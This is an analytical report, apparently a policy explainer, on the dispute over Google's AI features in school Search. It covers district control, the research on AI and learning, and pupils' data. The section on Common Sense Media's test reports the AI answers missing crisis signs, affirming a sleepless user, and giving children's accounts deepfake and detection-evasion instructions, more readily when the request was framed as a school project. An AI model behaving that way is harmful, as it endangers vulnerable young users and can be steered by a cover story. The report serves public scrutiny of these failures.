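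The AFT's November statement is less consistent with its earlier policy. The union complained that Google was withdrawing its tools, but in July its delegates had voted to campaign to keep providers out of schools if they couldn't or wouldn't meet the AFT's standards. Switching Gemini off by default is also close to what the AFT wants for elementary schools.

The main conflict between Google's terms and the AFT's policy is over Search. An AI Overview is student-facing AI, and it can appear whether or not a teacher is watching. An elementary school that followed the July resolution would have to leave Google Search off, even if its teachers wanted pupils to have the links. Based on its own policy, the AFT could have asked Google for a version of Search without AI for these schools.

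## Does the policy take the decision away from schools?

Education International accused Google of undermining democratic decision-making in education. Whether Google did so depends partly on who makes the decisions, and in the United States several public bodies share that responsibility.

### Who decides what pupils use

The US has about 13,000 school districts. In most of them, voters elect a school board, which sets policy, approves the budget and hires a superintendent to run the schools. The superintendent's staff choose and configure most of the software. The board can overrule them, though it seldom votes on individual settings.

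Some big cities work differently. In New York, the mayor appoints both the chancellor who runs the schools and most of the panel that votes on contracts. Chicago's mayors long had similar power, but the city's first fully elected school board takes office in January 2027.

States can set rules for all their districts, but on AI they have mostly offered advice. Most have published guidance for schools, according to Chalkbeat's *States urge schools to use AI* (2026). Ohio went further this summer and required every district to have an AI policy, Jiang reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026).

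The administrator who turns Search on or off works for people whom voters can remove. Hardly anyone will base their vote on AI Overviews, but a parent who dislikes the district's choice can find out who is responsible and campaign against them.

### Google's August rollout

Google had already annoyed many schools over control when it opened Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages in August. Google (2026) told administrators on 4 August that the rollout would start on 10 August, with the new tab on by default. Nothing changed in districts that had refused Gemini, but districts that had allowed Gemini tools before the tab existed got it unless they turned it off.

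Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, told Jiang that he had learned of the change from a news story. Gemini was off at his school because the teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it".

Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that schools normally set aside time to weigh a new feature before they adopt it, but this time had to decide almost immediately. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Microsoft, by contrast, keeps its chatbot, Copilot, off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on, and administrators can do so only for those aged 13 or over.

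In November Google gave Torney the default he wanted for the Gemini products.

### What New York and Los Angeles decided

On 2 September Mayor Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that pupils use themselves. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city made exceptions for pupils learning English, for career courses such as computer science and for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities.

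High schools may use AI within limits. Up to 50,000 pupils can take part in five pilot programmes, each with an approved tool and a trained teacher supervising. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

Mamdani said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city planned to use the year to find out more. Samuels told families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that a coalition of pupils, parents, educators, union representatives, officials and experts will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

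Los Angeles acted on the same day. According to Dale (2026), staff told the school board's new AI committee that they had blocked generative AI tools on district devices for all pupils, an estimated 378,000. Pupils aged 13 and over could previously use AI under supervision after taking a lesson on digital citizenship. The block also applies when a pupil signs in to a district account on a personal device, but the district can't stop pupils from doing homework with AI on a phone.

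The board had not voted for the block. In June it had restricted screen time and set up a committee to recommend an AI policy by the following year. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, said the block surprised her, though she largely agreed with it.

Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York did so a month later, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Those bans were technically simple because ChatGPT was a separate website, so a district could block its address without OpenAI's help. Google has put its AI on the same page as the search links. To remove the AI and keep the links, a district needs either Google's cooperation or a tool that alters the page.

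### The argument in four claims

The argument that Google is undermining democratic control comes down to four claims:

1. Public bodies should decide whether pupils use AI at school.
2. Some of those bodies have decided against it.
3. Google's policy makes that decision costly.
4. A supplier should not attach such a cost to a public decision.

Google hardly disputes that public bodies should decide, since Phillips himself said schools should control AI in their classrooms. People disagree more about which public body should decide. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, supports turning off the most troubling AI features but prefers rules made by schools or communities to a single rule for a huge district. She told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that families in a city like Los Angeles disagree about technology. The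 president of the Alphabet Workers Union would leave the decision to teachers. But under Google's terms, nobody at any of these levels can choose Search without AI.

That doesn't yet show that Google owes schools the option of Search without AI. A school board can reject a textbook, but it can't order the publisher to print an edition without the chapter it dislikes. It can only buy from another publisher or make the change a condition of buying, as large public buyers often do. So the right to decide what pupils use includes a right to refuse Google Search, which Google accepts, but a right to Search without AI needs a further argument about what suppliers owe schools.

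### Had the districts decided against AI in Search?

New York bars "software that uses student-facing generative AI" through eighth grade. Read literally, the ban includes Google Search, though the city's explanation for families doesn't mention Search. AI Overviews are also hard to reconcile with the high school rules, which allow generative AI only for specific approved purposes.

It isn't clear that either city had Search in mind in September. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that districts which "ban" generative AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem. Los Angeles at first told pupils not to interact with the summaries, which doesn't help much once a pupil has read the answer.

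By November, New York had asked Google to disable AI Overviews and Los Angeles had removed them. Merod's account could be read to mean that the Los Angeles block began in September, but the Associated Press's *Los Angeles Schools Block Google's AI Features, Consider Dropping Tech Giant's Products* (2026) places it in mid-November. Members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, spoke at the AI committee's meeting on Friday 13 November, and the summaries were gone by Monday. The later date is more convincing because the article gives a detailed sequence of events and the date fits the September advice to ignore the summaries.

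The district made no announcement. Parents sent the group videos of laptop screens to establish what had happened, and the district then confirmed that it had temporarily suspended AI Overviews. Staff in Los Angeles therefore restricted AI twice without a public vote, and parents found out afterwards both times.

This makes it harder to present the dispute as voters against a corporation. But it doesn't help Google's case much, because the staff answer to an elected board that could have reversed them, and the board member in charge of the subject supported the September restrictions. If Los Angeles should have decided more openly, the remedy is to hold a vote there.

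However, the claim that public bodies have decided against AI applies to only a minority of districts. Most have not adopted a ban like New York's, so Google's policy does not override any decision they have made, although it requires someone to make a choice.

### Does the policy narrow the choice?

Google says it is giving schools "more choice, not less", and judged by its own settings, this is correct. The policy adds a default that keeps everything off until schools are ready, and it doesn't remove an official setting for Search without AI, because there has never been one.

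This defence is awkward for Google because it implies that Google made the choice for schools. The Next Web reported that Google made AI Mode available to everyone, including education accounts, as soon as it launched in 2025. Districts that had accepted a search engine now had an AI feature in it as well. New York, for example, reviews the privacy and security of every tool before pupils may use it, but that review can't assess a feature the supplier adds later.

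The complaint about democracy therefore applies more strongly to Google's original decision to add AI than to the November policy. The new default undoes some of the harm, because an administrator will have to turn Search on, and a board member or parent can ask who did so and why.

Some districts, though, had found ways to restrict AI in Search that Google didn't offer. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive in August that many districts had stopped pupils from chatting with Google's AI summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed browser plug-ins that remove the summaries. By early December, software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround, Altavena reported.

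Whether Google's policy narrows the choice depends mainly on whether schools can keep using these tools. Google could redesign the results page so that they stop working, or forbid them in its contracts, and it has not publicly committed either way. The Associated Press reports that districts are considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company gives them a permanent workaround, which suggests that they don't expect the current ones to last.

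Districts that use the filters will lose very little as long as the filters keep working, but "more choice, not less" will be false for those districts if Google disables them. Small districts are at greater risk in either case because they are less likely to have staff who can test a filter and repair it when it fails.

To use even a filter that works, New York City would first have to turn on a service that its own rules appear to prohibit in the lower grades. It would then have to rely on another company's software to bring that service back within the rules.

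The timing creates a smaller but more certain problem. New York's coalition reports in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee has meetings scheduled until 7 April. Both districts set aside this school year to work out a policy. If Google makes its change early in 2027, as most reports predict, the districts will have to decide what to do about Search before their own reviews are finished. Google could avoid this by waiting until the summer holidays.

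### Is it wrong for a supplier to attach that cost?

Suppliers often make their terms hard to refuse. When a publisher stops printing a textbook and sells only the digital edition, it creates a problem for schools that dislike screens, but few people would call that an attack on democracy.

Google's critics think this case is different because of the company's power. "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children," Mamdani wrote in a post quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026). He also accused Google of using a monopoly to force AI into public schools. Gonez told the Los Angeles committee that it was "simply not acceptable" for vendors to try to override the district, Merod reported. Lila Byock, founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called the policy "bullying" and said Google was "refusing to take no for an answer",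 according to LA School Report.

"Dictate" and "override," like "force," overstate the policy's effect, because New York can keep its moratorium and Los Angeles can keep its block. "Bullying" is more accurate, since a bully can leave someone free to refuse and still punish them for refusing.

Whether Google is putting unfair pressure on districts depends on how easily they can replace Search and whether Google could supply it without AI at a reasonable cost. If the two can't be separated, a district that loses Search is like any customer whose supplier has stopped making the old model. But if Google could separate them cheaply and chooses not to, it is using pupils' need for a search engine to get AI into schools that have refused it. Districts would then have good grounds to object, even though they would still make the final decision.

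Education International's charge is overstated on the narrower question of who decides. Districts still make the decision, but Google has made one option harder to choose. That matters in a democracy too, because a board that gives up its AI policy to keep Search has not been persuaded that the policy was wrong.

### Have any districts given way?

The three largest districts that had restricted AI had not eased their restrictions by early December. New York's moratorium remained in place, and Los Angeles had tightened its rules less than two weeks after Google's announcement.

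Chicago Public Schools blocked generative AI tools on pupils' accounts despite Google's terms, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. On 3 December its chief information officer, Ed Wagner, answering a question from board member Karen Zaccor, told a board committee that his office would update its web filters that night, test them for a week and then remove AI summaries from Google Search across the district. The district was also talking to other search companies and preparing a policy for the board (Kelleher, 2026, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*).

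The new board may want to go further than a filter. During the campaign, candidates signed a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium on generative AI in Chicago's schools, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). If the winners keep the pledge, Chicago will have the clearest democratic mandate of the three cities, because voters will have chosen a board that campaigned on the issue.

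However, these big districts are poor test cases for Google's influence because they have technical staff, press attention and enough pupils to interest a rival supplier. The change also hasn't taken effect, so none of them has had to teach without Search. A district with 2,000 pupils and one technician may well turn Search on in January without comment.

Parents have done much of the campaigning. Eng (2026), in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, reported opposition there within a week of the announcement. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that urges caution about AI, had told Klein in September that restrictions could push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products. Google's retreat on Gemini supports her view, though the company refused to change Search.

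Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy extortion, although *Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026) points out that this was a political criticism, not a finding that Google had broken the law. Lawmakers have also called for investigations of the company, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

Districts that welcome the change are much harder to find. None of the large districts in the news has praised it or announced that it will turn Search on under the new terms. That doesn't mean they all object, because a district that is content with AI Overviews only needs an administrator to change a setting and has no reason to announce it. Some schools may also welcome the new default for Gemini, especially those like Martin's in Ohio, where teachers have not had the training.

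The outcome of the dispute matters to those districts because some of Google's opponents want more than an off switch. On 1 December, lawyers for parents and students filed a class action in a federal court in Texas. They want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). The unions' argument for local control doesn't support an order that broad. If Google had to disable the features everywhere, a district that had studied Gemini and wanted it for its older pupils could no longer choose it.

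## Are the AI answers in Search good and safe for pupils?

Both unions see the safety and usefulness of AI tools in schools as an open question. The most detailed public test of the AI in Google Search is Common Sense Media's July 2026 assessment, which the AFT's petition relies on. Most of the evidence about learning comes from trials of chatbots and AI tutors, and much less concerns search engines.

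### What Common Sense Media tested

Between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media ran 2,624 test interactions with AI Overviews and AI Mode and audited more than 2,100 of the sources the answers cited. The researchers used accounts registered to children aged 11 and 15, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. A parent account supervised the 11-year-old's account, while the 15-year-old's had no active supervision. The answers were much the same for both ages, so the researchers combined the results.

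Most of the prompts imitated how children search, and some came from standard industry tests. The largest group, 652 prompts, was about mental health. The rest covered bias (600), relationships and age-appropriate content (502), recent events (280), history (278), homework (180), and deepfakes and voice cloning (132).

These were family accounts, not school accounts, and schools may add their own filters or monitoring. But the assessment describes a single version of Search for everyone under 18, so the results probably apply to school accounts that have no extra controls.

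### Pupils in distress

The researchers judged that 214 of the mental health prompts given to each feature clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral. AI Overviews offered either in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%. Common Sense Media's minimum standard is 95%.

| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews offered help | AI Mode offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% when explicit, about 50% when indirect | 96% |
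| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

Some of these groups were small, with 40 prompts on eating disorders and 30 on substance use, so one answer changes the score by about three percentage points. Most of the scores are too far below 95% for that to matter. AI Overviews did worst on mania, offering suitable help in 11% of cases. It replied "grindset locked in!" to a tester who boasted of three days without sleep.

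Some answers were worse than no answer. When one tester hinted at suicide while asking how a parent could get into the tester's Gmail account, AI Overviews explained how to set up that access. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. Only 2 of 60 answers about substance use suggested talking to a trusted adult.

Google's AI search failed all five of Common Sense Media's "Red Lines" for severe harm, which cover suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation and synthetic media, the reinforcement of delusions, disordered eating, and access to dangerous substances. Common Sense Media judged the two features together, and AI Mode's 96% on suicidal thoughts would have met the standard by itself. Both features gave the children's accounts instructions for making deepfakes and evading the software that detects them, and did so more consistently when the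 tester called it a school project.

The features handled emotional attachment well. Across about 500 prompts, they generally made clear that they were AI, turned down romantic advances and encouraged lonely users to seek human company.

The Guided Learning setting would replace open-ended chat but probably leave AI Overviews in place for some searches. A district that chose it out of caution could therefore lose open-ended chat, which did better with pupils in crisis than AI Overviews did. Google may have improved AI Overviews since July, but a district should ask before assuming that Guided Learning is safer in every respect.

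### Accuracy, sources and homework

AI Overviews correctly answered 85% to 90% of questions about settled facts, and AI Mode answered 90% to 100%. On news from the previous few days, each was fully accurate about three-quarters of the time.

The AI answers did worse when the question contained a mistake. AI Mode rejected false premises about 80% of the time, but AI Overviews did so only about half the time. When asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy, AI Overviews named a defendant and summarized the decision. A pupil who misremembers something from class could easily type that kind of question.

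On history questions, 92% of answers were adequate or better, but 43% of questions produced materially different answers when repeated word for word. A teacher who tries a question before the lesson therefore can't know what each pupil will see. Ordinary search results change too, but two pupils who open the same web page read the same text.

The answers averaged nearly eight citations each. Only 30% of the citations led to high-quality sources such as government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research, while 29% led to forums, social media posts and other material with no editor. All the citations looked alike on the page. A citation shows only that Search retrieved the source, not that the source supports the sentence beside it.

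AI Mode completed all 180 homework tasks, half maths problem sets and half humanities essays. In one case it put the answers in a table, then offered to write out the working. Google's November plan responds to this finding. Common Sense Media had recommended that Search steer pupils towards learning support when a query looks like homework, and Guided Learning is meant to do that.

Common Sense Media gave the AI features in Search an overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk", the lowest of its five levels. The features rated high or unacceptable risk on seven of eight principles. Any product that causes severe harm often enough gets the lowest overall rating, however well it does elsewhere, so the rating is better read as a warning about recurring serious failures than as a description of the typical answer.

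### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson told Axios that the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike the way people really search (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*). The company also said it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses (Grabenstein, 2026, *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*). Its own tests had produced better answers, according to Klein (2026, *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*), and it warned that wrongly assuming a user was in crisis could do harm.

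The charge that the statements were ambiguous is fair for some of the indirect ones, but much weaker for the explicit statements about suicide, 29% of which AI Overviews missed. AI Mode recognised many more of the warning signs, so Google's software can detect at least some of those that AI Overviews missed.

Google and Common Sense Media disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. Common Sense Media argues that showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. Google's worry about false alarms makes more sense when an answer treats the user as ill than when a phone number appears under an ordinary answer.

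Google's failure to reproduce the responses doesn't prove much either. The same prompt can produce a different answer each time, so a bad answer may be real and still not appear when Google tries again. For the same reason, one alarming screenshot is weak evidence of how often such answers occur, and percentages across many prompts are better evidence. Google told Common Sense Media before publication that it had made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the researchers hadn't checked those changes.

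eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) pointed out a more basic limit of the method: a stress test does not measure how often children meet harmful answers. The researchers deliberately concentrated on dangerous subjects, so the 58% is a detection rate for pupils who disclose a crisis. Converting it into a rate of harm per pupil or per search would require knowing how many pupils make such disclosures to a search engine. Google is far better placed than anyone else to find out, and Common Sense Media has asked it to publish safety data by age group.

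The assessment also gives no results for a page of links without AI, which is what many critics want. Such a page could also fail a pupil. When AI Mode declined to answer an indirect statement about suicide, it returned links that included two forums where users discussed suicidal thoughts. The researchers preferred the verified crisis box in Google's traditional results to AI-written text, but they didn't test whether those results would detect risk in more of the same prompts.

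Axios reported that Common Sense Media's institute for testing AI receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The AFT's petition and its main evidence therefore both come from organisations with financial ties to Google's rivals. Common Sense Media (2026) says it keeps full editorial independence, and it has also published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude. It describes its method in enough detail for outsiders to attempt a similar test, which is more reassuring than its promise of independence.

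### Why a quick answer can raise marks and lower learning

A pupil who copies an AI answer may get a better mark for the homework but miss the practice it was supposed to provide. The mark then doesn't show what the pupil can do alone, as an exam would. In *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026), Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says that developers train AI models to "do the work for the user", but that students have to do the work themselves to learn.

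The best-known test of this in schools is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025. About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some had a plain chatbot, and others had a tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld answers. Both used GPT-4, a now very old OpenAI model from 2023. Students with the plain chatbot got better marks in practice but did 17% worse in an exam without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

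A newer model would make fewer maths mistakes, but that wouldn't necessarily help, because pupils can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one and have less reason to check it.

Signs of the same problem also appear outside experiments. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths practice platform, by US students from fifth grade to college. They compared text problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In later supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. This wasn't a randomized trial, and the researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but one would expect this pattern if students had skipped the practice.

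Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describe both studies in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review published on 10 November. It covers 52 studies that can support claims about cause and effect, 42 of them on AI that students use themselves. The March edition, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), had found no such study of students in US K-12 schools, and the November update added five. Most of the newer work still concerns university students, and much of it has not been peer-reviewed.

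Averaging all the research has its own problems. Several recent papers that pool many studies rate AI in education highly, but a new review found them deeply flawed, according to *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026).

### When AI helps

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in only half of the laboratory sessions. On an immediate test without AI, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, whose average was 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

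How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Most users asked it for explanations, and they tended to keep their gains. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session but lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. This second group was only 9% of users, perhaps seven people, and they chose to use AI that way, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

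Contractor and Reyes explain the difference with a simple model in which students learn by reading and by writing. AI that explains things makes an hour of reading more productive, but AI that writes the essay removes a reason to read or write, because the student's own effort no longer improves the result. Whether students learn more or less depends on which effect is larger.

The experiment gave both groups the same amount of time, but a pupil doing homework can stop as soon as they get an answer. In a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 85 Brazilian undergraduates, those who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, while the others spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT users also did worse in a surprise test 45 days later.

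Two small studies compared chatbots with search engines, which is closer to the choice schools face. Stadler and colleagues (2024) asked 91 German university students to research a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group found the work less demanding but reasoned less well in their recommendations. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 55 adults, most of them students, write essays. Of those who used ChatGPT, 83% couldn't quote from their own essay afterwards, compared with 11% of those who used a search engine or no tool. Both studies were of adults, and the first used ChatGPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4. Neither included AI Overviews, which put a summary and links on the same page. Still, the studies give some support to the view that finding and reading sources is useful work, and that a ready-made summary may spare pupils too much of it.

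### AI tutors in schools

Tutoring software that withholds answers has a better record, though not a consistent one.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to pupils who were stuck. These pupils corrected their mistakes as well as pupils taught by human tutors did, and they did better than those pupils on the next topic. But human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it, so the trial supports AI as an assistant to a tutor and can't show what would happen if a pupil used the model alone at home.

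The largest recent American trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 pupils in grades six to eight (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 20 schools, who practised maths on a computer platform with or without an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions, and they had learned no more overall when tested later. The tutor did help with one practised item when the platform required pupils to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Hints may be of little use unless something requires pupils to keep working.

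Other studies suggest that withholding answers is not always better. Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of GPT-5 feedback on 199 American college students. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better in the later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) found that adding prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot made no significant difference to how much 241 German pupils in grades seven to nine learned. However, Kao and colleagues (2025) reported that 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders argued and reasoned better after working with ChatGPT's question-asking study mode than after feedback from classmates or no extra help.

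Walker and colleagues conclude that AI looks more promising for explaining and guiding practice than for producing work, but neither use has consistent effects. The quality of the hints may be one reason for the mixed results. The hints in the Turkish trial drew on guidance from teachers, while those that failed to help American college students came from the AI itself.

### What Google's evidence for Guided Learning shows

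Google cited two trials when it announced Guided Learning for Search and Classroom in November, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). The larger trial was in Sierra Leone and the other was at the University of Tokyo.

Google's LearnLM team ran the Sierra Leone trial with Fab AI, which the trial's public registration names as the evaluator. The registration, *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement* (by Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar), lists Google DeepMind and the country's education ministry as collaborators. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation also supported the trial. Google was therefore closely involved in testing its own product, although the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

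*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. Researchers randomly assigned classrooms either to use Guided Learning in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue with normal lessons. Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher at the end. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

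That is a good result for an eight-week programme. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The conversion implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so it isn't a reason to expect US pupils to gain a year and a half from the same tool.

Google also reports a larger gain, 0.38 standard deviations, for the 69% of pupils who reached the target of 12 hours' use. This figure probably comes from crediting the whole gain to those pupils and assuming that the rest gained nothing, since dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives almost the same number. The 0.258 figure is a better guide to what a school might get because it includes everyone in the classrooms that received the tool.

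The trial compared the programme with ordinary lessons, so the gain reflects everything that changed. Walker and colleagues report that teachers set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs from prepared prompts, and the class discussed the work. A programme with computers, pair work and the same preparation might have achieved some of the gain without AI, and the trial can't separate these causes.

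Guided Learning behaved much as Google promised. Ghahramani (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that it gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76%. Pupils who were already stronger at maths benefited most, which is a concern for schools that hope AI will help those who have fallen behind.

The Tokyo trial is closer to using a search engine, since it compared Guided Learning with standard online resources. More than 300 university students studied statistics for half a day. Those with only the standard resources improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. Google called the results preliminary and had not published the full report when it briefed journalists. How students at a leading university use the tool is also weak evidence of how a sixth-grader would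 use it.

### Would the gains carry over to Search?

Google can fairly claim measurable gains from Guided Learning, but not for the way it now plans to use it in Search. The pupils in Sierra Leone used the tool in a scheduled lesson with a partner and a teacher, whereas a pupil who types a homework question into Search may be alone, tired and mainly interested in finishing.

Even in those supervised lessons, pupils asked for a solution in 25% of their questions in the first week. Ghahramani reported that this fell to 10% by the last week, perhaps because pupils got used to working with the tool and their teachers kept them working. Search has no teacher to keep pupils working, and no rule like the one in the American trial that made pupils get three answers right before they could move on.

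Short factual queries may not trigger Guided Learning, so a pupil could also look up dates and definitions one at a time and assemble the homework answer from ordinary AI Overviews. Anyone annoyed by the tutor's questions can use a personal account on a phone instead. A pupil who wants help could well learn more from Guided Learning than from a finished answer, but the feature's average effect could be much smaller in Search than in the classroom.

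The American pilot could test this properly if Google compared pupils who have Guided Learning in Search with similar pupils who have only links, then tested both groups without AI some weeks later. Counting users or asking pupils whether they like the feature would not be enough. In a trial with 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that pupils preferred a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, although they understood and remembered less with it.

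### Younger and older pupils

Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reported that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skill the child is developing.

There is hardly any evidence of benefit for elementary schools. None of the studies of student-facing AI in the Stanford review lists pupils below fifth grade, and the Sierra Leone trial admitted only pupils aged 13 or over. This doesn't prove harm, but it doesn't meet the NEA's condition that data should show a tool works for the people who will use it. The safety findings are also more worrying for this age group. Common Sense Media found that Search gives a 9-year-old the same answers as a 17-year-old, with no change in length or vocabulary.

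Klein reported that Common Sense Media advises elementary schools to keep pupils off Google Search and to use databases that school librarians have checked. A school that follows this advice loses little under Google's new default if it has those databases and someone to maintain them.

The evidence is more mixed in middle school. The large American trial found no overall gain there, but two studies of Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing, found that sixth-graders who used it scored higher on state tests than those who had standard lessons. In both studies, Schechter and colleagues (2025) compared existing groups rather than assigning pupils at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Coursemojo is also part of the curriculum, so its results are better evidence about planned lessons with AI than about AI that appears whenever a pupil looks something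 up.

The case for using AI is strongest in high schools, especially where a teacher chooses the tool and pupils later have to work without it. New York's supervised pilots fit that description better than unrestricted AI Mode. Results from American undergraduates suggest that older pupils may also get more out of a chatbot that explains things, though the Turkish high school students who had a plain chatbot did worse in their exam.

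The 15-year-old's test account, however, got no safer answers than the 11-year-old's. Justin Reich of MIT told Grabenstein that teachers can't realistically manage these risks for Google and should probably turn many of the features off until the company fixes them. A high school that keeps Search on can at least follow Common Sense Media's advice to counsellors to make sure pupils know where else to go for help.

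## What happens to pupils' data when Search is turned on?

In its November statement, the AFT asked Google for stronger privacy and data protection but didn't name any specific safeguards. Google already makes detailed promises about pupils' data, but the strongest ones cover Docs, Classroom and the Gemini chatbot, not Search.

### Two sets of terms

Google divides the products that school accounts can access into core and additional services. In its privacy notice for school accounts, last changed on 13 August, Google (2026) lists Gmail, Docs, Drive and Classroom as core services, along with the school version of the Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook. Search, Maps and YouTube are additional services, which Google makes for the general public and which schools may choose to add.

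The table draws on that notice and on a comparison that Google publishes for administrators.

| | Core services, such as Docs and the Gemini chatbot | Additional services, such as Search |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | The school's contract with Google | Google's general terms and privacy policy; the school notice prevails where its commitments differ |
| Use of what pupils write | To provide, secure and monitor the services, on the school's instructions | To provide and improve Google's services and develop new ones |
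| Advertising | None | Possible, but not personalised for K-12 pupils |
| Security | Independent auditors check it against international standards | Google applies its own standards |

AI Mode is part of Search, so a pupil's conversation with it comes under the additional terms. If the pupil asked the Gemini chatbot the same question, the school's contract would apply. A district that refuses the chatbot out of caution but turns on Search therefore gets generative AI under weaker terms than the chatbot's.

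Google tells administrators that it does not use the Search history saved in school accounts to train generative AI models. That history can include the AI's answers as well as the pupil's questions. Google makes a broader promise about its Gemini chatbot in *A Guide to AI in Education* (2025), which says that nobody reviews school users' chats and that Google doesn't use them to improve AI models. The promise for Search doesn't mention human review, activity outside the saved history, or other kinds of model, such as those that rank results. Google may well refrain from these uses too, but schools can't hold it to that because it hasn't promised to.

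The 2025 guide also promises in general terms that data from Workspace for Education will never train AI models, and a busy administrator could take that promise to cover Search. The guide describes Google's generative AI tools as off by default for under-18s, but the August rollout of Gemini in Classroom made that description outdated.

Google doesn't use a K-12 pupil's account information or past activity to target ads, but it may choose ads based on the current query, the time of day or the content of the page. A pupil who searches for running shoes might see a shoe ad at the time, but that search shouldn't lead to more shoe ads the following week.

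### The new history setting

Google scheduled two new settings for school accounts, starting in November 2026. Search Services History saves a pupil's searches, information from the sites they visit through Search, AI responses, uploaded images and voice recordings. It can also save the device's general location. Personalized Recommendations uses this history and other account activity to shape what the pupil sees. For example, Google says a pupil could return to earlier searches during a long research project, or get a science explanation that builds on their past questions.

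Common Sense Media described the setting as opt-out and part of a "default-on pattern" that includes under-18 school accounts. Google's instructions are less clear. Google tells administrators they can "opt out" of recommendations for under-18s, which suggests it allows them by default. But it also refers to pupils who "enable" recommendations, which suggests the pupil has to act. Google explains how to turn history off but doesn't state whether it starts on. A district would do best to check the defaults on a test account.

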